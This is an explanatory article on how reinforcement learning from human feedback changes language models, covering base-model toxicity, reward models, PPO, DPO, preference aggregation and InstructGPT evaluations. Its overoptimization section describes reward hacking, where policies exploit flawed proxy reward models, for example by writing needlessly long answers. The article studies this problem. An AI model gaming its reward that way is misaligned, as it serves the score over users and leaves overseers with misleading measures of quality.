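# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes instruction-following and helpfulness

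## Why models trained only to predict text were unhelpful and sometimes toxic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, to make it follow people's instructions. OpenAI used RLHF to make the first ChatGPT in 2022, and most chat assistants since then have gone through some version of it.

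Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern earlier the same year in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, further with RLHF and called the result InstructGPT. The labellers OpenAI paid to write and compare answers much preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. Their preference doesn't establish that the outputs did what users had asked or that they needed less correction, which are separate claims. A reader can prefer an answer that misses half the request, and even an answer that meets every requirement can take an hour to fix.

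These claims usually compare a model trained with RLHF to a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, before any training to behave as an assistant.

### Predicting a page and answering a person

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. During training, developers run real text through the model, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, 175 billion of them in the largest GPT-3) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to minimise is

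L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it in light of everything before it. To produce text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

The prediction objective does not account for what a user wants. It rewards continuations that resemble what usually comes next in the training text, most of which comes from the web. Sometimes the most likely continuation is also the useful one, as it is after "The capital of France is". This is less true of instructions, because the web text that follows an instruction often does not carry it out. An exam question may be followed by another exam question, or a forum request by a complaint that somebody asked the same thing last week. Ouyang and colleagues call the prediction objective "misaligned" for this reason. A bigger model predicts the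 same pages better, but they point out that size alone does not make it better at following a user's intent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the example of a prompt, in French, asking for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story requests in French: one about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales, one about a young man who has an adventure with a girl in a distant age, and one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is a rather good prediction, because a request like the original could come from a sheet of writing exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. The new requests even kept to the theme. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, began a story about a lost and exhausted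 frog.

GPT-3 failed similarly on a question about code. The researchers gave it a short Python function and asked what the list named C was for. The model returned four lettered options, as in a multiple-choice test, and picked none of them.

Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to show the behaviour, although they did not choose among the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, and that it could handle tasks in other languages if the user prompted it more carefully. The examples are therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 could not write the story, but better evidence that a plain request was an unreliable way to get it. Not every bad answer comes from mistaking the type of document, either. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 made up a spiritual dialogue about the flavour of smelly feet, and InstructGPT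 also accepted the false premise.

### Toxic text from harmless openings

Web pages also contain insults, slurs and threats, so a model that predicts web pages well must give such text some probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how easily language models produce it.

RealToxicityPrompts took its sentences from a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers scored the sentences for toxicity and drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the scale, because a random sample would have contained very little toxic text. They then split each of the 100,000 sentences in half, used the first half (about 12 tokens on average) as the prompt, and scored both halves separately. About 22,000 of the prompts counted as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic.

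Gehman and colleagues scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. Its makers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The tool returns a number between 0 and 1, calibrated so that it can be read as a probability, and the researchers set the threshold for toxicity at 0.5. They acknowledge that the tool relies heavily on particular words and overrates the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity ("I'm a gay man") or uses African American English. It also seems somewhat less reliable on text written by language models. When three of the researchers judged samples themselves, they agreed with the tool on 88% of comparisons for human-written web text, but on only 80% for text from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

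The team tested five base-model set-ups. Three were generations of GPT, and the other two were CTRL, a model that accepts a code for the kind of text to write, run once in a web style and once in a Wikipedia style. Each set-up produced 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
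|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 44% | 82% |

The GPT-3 figure means that half of the harmless openings led to a toxic continuation at least once in 25 tries, though people sometimes repeat it as if half of all outputs were toxic. If every opening carried the same risk, about 2.7% of continuations would be toxic, since 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ is roughly 0.5. But openings differ in risk, and a very risky one adds many toxic continuations while counting only once in the table, so 2.7% is the minimum average for this set of prompts.

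The prompt set is harsher than ordinary use. Around 50,000 of the original sentences, or half, came from the upper two bands of the toxicity scale, yet only 22,000 prompts scored as toxic. So at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are first halves of sentences that the tool rated toxic as a whole. An ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, is not the start of such a sentence. The experiment shows that base models could produce toxic text without provocation, but not how often an ordinary user would have encountered it.

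*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model of that name, reports a similar test in which the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompt. When the prompt had low toxicity, at least one continuation was still very likely to be toxic. The researchers judged that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for applications.

The toxicity comes partly from the training text. Gehman and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data and found a good deal of offensive material, including news articles shared in communities that Reddit had banned. The prompt also matters because, as in the frog example, the model continues the text it is given. Without a prompt, CTRL in its Wikipedia style was clearly less toxic than the other models, but it lost most of that advantage when given web sentences to continue. All five set-ups produced at least one extremely toxic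 continuation (a score of 0.9 or more) for each of 1,225 prompts. Many of these prompts were already toxic. The innocuous ones tended to end in an open quotation mark or a phrase like "full of", where an insult is a fairly likely next word.

### What operators did about it

Users had several ways of coping with a base model, most of which involved writing the request as the start of a document whose natural continuation was the answer. In a few-shot prompt, they wrote some finished examples of the task, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. To get a story about a frog, they could supply two frog stories and leave room for a third, or write the first lines and let the model continue.

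GPT-3's customers seem to have learned not to give it plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rarely sent them, so labellers had to write the first batch of instruction-like prompts themselves. The researchers also wanted GPT-3 at its best for a fair comparison, so two of them held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for the two best prefixes to put before a user's instruction. The winner was the prefix whose outputs scored highest on a model trained to predict labellers' preferences. Labellers preferred GPT-3's outputs with the prefix, but finding it took specialists a couple of hours and a scoring model that ordinary customers did not have.

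Another way to get a usable answer was to sample repeatedly and keep the best result. If GPT-3 answers the question about the Python list half the time, four independent attempts will contain at least one answer about 94% of the time. But someone has to read all four and be able to tell which one is right. Each extra sample also raises the chance that at least one output is toxic.

Word filters took little compute but only slightly reduced toxic output. Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from generating any word on a list of profanity and slurs. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 43%, and the share for toxic prompts fell from 88% to 81%. Text can be toxic without containing any of the blocked words. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents lowered the 48% to 23%, but that requires access to the model's parameters and the means to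 train it. PPLM, which uses a second model to steer the text while the first generates it, reached 17%. This figure understates PPLM's toxicity relative to the other methods, because the team sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. They sampled fewer because each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

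The operator rewrote by hand or threw away whatever got past all this. That labour is easy to forget when comparing the raw outputs of different models, and ratings of those outputs do not measure it.

### What "helpful" is supposed to mean

Instruction-following is narrower than helpfulness. An output follows an instruction if it attempts the right task and meets the constraints, which are the explicit requirements in the request, such as a limit of two paragraphs. A helpful output has to help the user with the task they actually have, which depends on both their explicit and implicit intent. Explicit intent is what the user wrote down. Implicit intent is what they would expect without having to write it, for instance that the answer is true and doesn't insult anybody. GPT-3's list of story ideas did not satisfy the explicit intent of the frog request. A story in clumsy French that broke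 off after a paragraph would have satisfied it but still disappointed the user.

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark, yes or no, whether each output attempted the wrong task and whether it met the prompt's constraints, and rate its overall quality from 1 to 7. But their main measure was which output labellers preferred. They acknowledge as a weakness that the labellers had not written the prompts and so had to guess a stranger's intent from a few lines of text.

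The researchers adopted a standard from Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, that a model should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. Nobody could compare GPT-3's statements with its beliefs, so the team measured whether the statements were true instead. The three goals can also conflict when a user asks for something harmful. The researchers put helpfulness to the user first in training, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so an answer rated better in training could be rated worse in evaluation.

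In October 2026 OpenAI made "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of the phrase: "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". According to passages reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), this rules out a model following instructions only literally, seeking immediate approval, or privately deciding what someone "really" wants.

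Developers have two main ways of moving a base model towards such a standard. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. Preference training, which includes RLHF, trains it on judgements that one answer is better than another.

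## Theory: how comparisons between answers change a model

Developers normally use both methods, and imitation comes first. In supervised fine-tuning, labellers write answers to prompts, and the model trains on them with the same loss as before, so that each token of the labeller's answer becomes more probable given the prompt and the answer so far. After thousands of these examples, the model is much less likely to continue a request for a frog story with three more requests. This fine-tuned model is the reference model in the formulas below, because later training starts from it and the formulas measure change against it.

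Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to one prompt, and a labeller picks the better of two or ranks them all. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

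### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Training it requires a rule that connects those numbers to labellers' choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

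P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. If the reward model puts one answer 1 above the other, the loss is 0.31 when the label agrees and 1.31 when it does not. A gap of 3 would cut the first figure to 0.05 but raise the second to 3.05. So if 73% of labellers favour an answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, where it is 0.58, and a gap of 3 would bring it to 0.86. The fitted gap records how often people agree about a pair.

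Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change any predicted preference. No particular reward value therefore marks the point where an answer becomes good or does what the prompt asked. If two answers both exceed a 100-word limit, one is still chosen as better, and the reward model trains on that choice as it does on any other.

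### From a score to new probabilities

The last stage changes the language model itself. In this role it is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely have written. The number β sets the price of moving.

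If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the best choice would have a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a model can respond to an instruction in just three ways. Each response's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products for all three responses, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

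| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Partly follows it | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Fully follows it | 3 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20. Halving β squares them, so the last one rises to about 403 and the model mostly gives the answer that fully follows the instruction.

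In this example, the model goes from following the instruction one time in twenty to nearly nine times in ten without learning any new answers. But an answer that starts with zero probability stays there however high its reward, and one that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts will almost never appear in training. These limits are a good reason to begin with demonstrations. The formula also describes an ideal, since a real network cannot set each probability separately. All its answers depend on the same parameters, so training on some prompts changes the answers to others, for better or worse.

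Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it for real text would take too much computation. RLHF instead approaches the solution by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round of PPO for a language model, the policy first writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus the expected score, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

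PPO saves work by making several updates from each batch of answers, but the advantages describe the policy that wrote those answers and become less accurate as the policy changes. The algorithm therefore removes the incentive to move the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, if a good token had a probability of 0.10, the objective gives no further reward for raising it past 0.12 in that batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. Clipping applies only to each step, and the KL penalty restrains the model's total distance from the reference model.

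Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms of the ideal solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The table confirms this. At β = 1, the answer that fully follows the instruction rises from 0.05 to 0.42, a log ratio of 2.13, and the one that partly follows it rises from 0.25 to 0.285, a log ratio of 0.13. The difference is 2, exactly the gap between their rewards. Substituting the log ratios into the reward-model loss gives

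loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without generating new text. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Under ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy. In practice they can differ, partly because DPO learns only from answers that somebody has already compared, while PPO keeps generating new ones for the reward model to score.

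### Why comparisons may teach what demonstrations do not

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Liu and colleagues give this as a main reason for collecting comparisons. Another they give is that qualities like tone and creativity have no single correct example to imitate. Many people who could not write a good French story about a frog in ancient Greece could say which of two was better. But the advantage depends on the task. Finding a subtle bug in a long program can take as long as writing the program, and a hurried labeller may pick the version that looks tidier.

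Imitation also copies people's mistakes as often as people make them. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about it, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Likewise, if one demonstration in ten breaks a length limit, a perfect imitator breaks it one time in ten. Training on comparisons can push that rate towards zero, as long as labellers notice these errors and mark them down.

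A comparison identifies a particular answer to avoid, whereas demonstrations contain no bad answers labelled as bad. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations makes a bad answer less probable only because it makes the demonstrated answers more probable and probabilities must add up to 1. Good answers that nobody happened to write become less probable for the same reason.

Supervised fine-tuning also creates a mismatch between training and use. During training the model always continues a human's text, but afterwards it continues its own, and an odd phrase early on can lead to text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has produced, including the odd phrases. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, a 2024 paper, compared many training methods on toy problems and full-scale language models. It found that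 methods that sampled from the current model, or that lowered the probability of some answers, generally did better than methods that only raised the probability of good answers in a fixed dataset. PPO does both, while DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers but does not sample from the current model.

PPO sometimes beats DPO, which is slightly puzzling because PPO's reward model trains on the same labelled pairs and so cannot hold any information about people's preferences that DPO lacks. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers an explanation for tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. On such tasks, a fairly simple reward model can fit the comparisons, so PPO only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO has to search all policies. The paper reports evidence for this explanation, which gives no reason to expect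 an advantage on tasks where recognising a good answer is as hard as writing one.

### Too much of an imperfect score

The objective rewards answers that labellers are predicted to prefer. It has no separate term for whether an answer meets the prompt's constraints or how long it will take someone to fix. These affect training only to the extent that labellers notice them and choose between answers on that basis. If labellers usually prefer a fluent answer that exceeds a word limit to a clumsy one that stays within it, RLHF will make the model exceed word limits more often.

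Even with perfect labellers, the reward model would make errors, because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. Training then moves the policy towards whatever gets a high score, including answers that the reward model overrates. Raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose is called reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, in which policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

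To measure the effect, the researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the labellers with a reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they treated as the true measure of answer quality.

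They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

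reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects the early gain, and b reflects the strength of the later decline. On the best-of-n curve, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so optimizing against them kept raising the gold score for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times brought no improvement, but four times as much fresh data helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

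At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with the KL penalty had no higher gold scores than runs without it, a smaller benefit than the theory might suggest. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Random error in the reward model does not explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of any proxy gain is real on average, so the expected true score still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training comparisons, where the relation between proxy and true reward breaks down. This is a reason to collect new comparisons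 on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model during training. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances simply add up, splitting a run into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k.

The main weakness of the experiment, as the researchers acknowledge, is that no people took part. It measures the gap between a reward model and its labeller, but not the gap between what labellers choose and what users need. If a labeller believed a confident falsehood and preferred it, even a reward model that perfectly matched the labeller's choices would reward the falsehood.

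Gao and colleagues also found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits how much the model can improve. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference model risks optimizing for the reward model's errors. Adding data alone also brings slow progress, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

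Their test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and M itself for 57.1%. But log M accounted for 99.0%, so that series barely distinguishes the two logarithmic rules. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels were free of noise. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from more varied prompts. Like the earlier study, theirs used no human labels. They also did not train a policy, but only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

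### Treating many people as one

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer one reward, as if all the labels came from one slightly inconsistent person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This harms the students who need the grant much more than it helps the majority.

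Suppose 80% of users value the answer that omits the grant 0.1 more, while the other 20% value the answer that mentions it 2 more. On average, users then value the answer that mentions the grant 0.32 more. But if users always choose the answer they value more, the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.39 higher.

That result depends on users always choosing the answer they prefer. If each user's choices instead follow Bradley–Terry, people who hardly care choose almost at random. The majority then picks its favourite only 52% of the time and the minority picks its own 88% of the time, so the answer with the grant wins 56% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. How consistently people choose therefore gives some information about how much they care, but very little when preferences are strong, because someone who already picks the same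 answer 99% of the time would pick it barely more often if they cared ten times as much.

With more than two answers, the pooled reward also depends on which answers were compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over the other answers. If 55% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and everyone always picks their favourite, A gets the higher reward. This changes if the comparisons also include C, a paraphrase of B that everybody finds very slightly worse. A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B beats C every time, so B's average rises to 72.5% and B gets a higher reward than A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, expect this to matter for language models,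 which tend to produce many versions of the same answer. They add that Borda counts favour answers that most people find acceptable, which can mean bland ones.

Halpern and colleagues also show that a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeller agreed on them. This can happen because a real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, and fitting the other comparisons can reduce the total loss more than fitting that pair. The proof constructs special cases for a simple type of reward model, so it does not establish how often this happens.

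*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility can be lost when a model is trained on comparisons. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter s sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With one comparison per person, no training method can guarantee a distortion below roughly s/2. At s = 5, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5.

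RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most on the order of s². Distortion can grow exponentially in s when KL divergence is limited. DPO does equally badly in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the single reward with head-to-head comparisons between policies, achieves the s/2 bound.

These are worst cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and a colleague, 2026) analyses RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards and traces the exponential one to a mismatch between the distribution of the answers people compared and that of the reference model's answers. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as s·B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two distributions. If no answer is more than 20 times as common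 in one as in the other, B is about 3. When the distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The researchers conclude in their lay summary that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

Developers have some control over this mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from their own supervised models, which kept the two distributions close. Developers who apply a public preference dataset to a different model cannot assume the distributions are close. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the dataset's preferred answers, which narrows the gap.

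A policy that does well on average can still serve a group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that even the optimal guarantee of Nash learning covers only the population as a whole. It investigates whether a policy that draws on users' settings and saved memory could extend that guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. Without such context, a student who needs a Pell Grant and one who doesn't get answers from the same distribution when they type the same question.

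## Blind comparisons by human raters

In a blind comparison, a person reads two or more outputs for the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which, then picks the better one or ranks them all. The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which people prefer one model's output to the other's, so 50% means no overall preference. Most of the early evidence for RLHF comes from blind comparisons.

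### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI tested RLHF on summarisation before applying it to instructions in general. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, since people often end long posts there with a short summary. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limits how much length can sway a judgement.

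The models first learned to imitate the posters' summaries. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries. The researchers fitted a reward model to about 65,000 of these choices and trained the policy against it, using PPO with a KL penalty. In the final test, labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summary by an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the one the poster had written. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. This fits the theory that a model trained to imitate people will struggle to do better than they do, while a model trained on comparisons can. But the posters' summaries weren't very hard to improve on. Labellers gave them a perfect 7 out of 7 only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters and 20% for a supervised model of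 that size.

The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for part of the gain. Correcting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points and left the larger model at around 65%. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models. Labellers also scored accuracy, coherence and coverage separately. The RLHF models led on all three, most clearly on coverage, where extra words help.

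The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. To test this, the researchers had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model was much better at detecting changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time.

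Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately over-optimised. Using an earlier reward model, they trained a series of policies with different KL penalties and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the posters'. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, until its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a reward model in place of the labellers. Because people judged the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study, the decline is not just an artefact of using one model to grade another.

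In an earlier project, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This training made the labels more consistent, but it also means that the 61% comes from readers whom OpenAI had taught to apply its own idea of a good summary.

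The project took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Because of the cost, the team did not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned more from comparisons than it would have from better demonstrations.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from a single task to the range of prompts OpenAI's customers wrote. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. A screening test measured how well candidates spotted sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered delicate prompts.

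Most prompts came from customers who had used an earlier, purely supervised version of InstructGPT in OpenAI's online Playground. The mix differed a good deal from stage to stage:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

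The third stage needed no new human labels. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, and over 96% of the data was in English. The researchers tested the model on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

On the test prompts, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Customers had written these prompts for an instruction-following model, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

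The yes-or-no labels come closer to measuring instruction-following. InstructGPT attempted the wrong task less often than GPT-3 and met the prompt's constraints more often. About a quarter of the reward-model prompts contained a constraint. In closed tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 invented content in 41% of these outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. That is a big improvement, but an operator would still have to check every summary, because nothing marks the ones with invented content.

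The models that raters preferred were not always more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, human judges found small but significant gains for InstructGPT over GPT-3, except in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. That model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though labellers preferred it to the much larger GPT-3.

This fine-tuning took far less computation than training GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). The supervised stage added 4.9 and the reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2% of the original. These figures leave out the labellers' time, but Ouyang and colleagues put its cost at a fraction of GPT-3's too. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more training of this kind was a better investment than a larger model.

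### The 73% over supervised fine-tuning

The 85% reflects all of the training GPT-3 received after pretraining, including the demonstrations. InstructGPT's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning is more informative about the effect of preferences. That rate was 73.4%, give or take 2 points.

The supervised model was a strong baseline. The researchers trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations because the extra passes raised its preference ratings, even though it began to overfit after the first pass. They then selected the version that scored highest on the reward model.

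Still, the 73% does not isolate the effect of switching from demonstrations to comparisons. Labellers wrote 89% of the supervised model's training prompts, while the reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts, which resemble the test set more closely. InstructGPT was also trained using rankings on another 33,000 prompts, and nobody spent the same money on more demonstrations for the supervised model. InstructGPT also started from a slightly different supervised model, which was trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with some web text mixed in.

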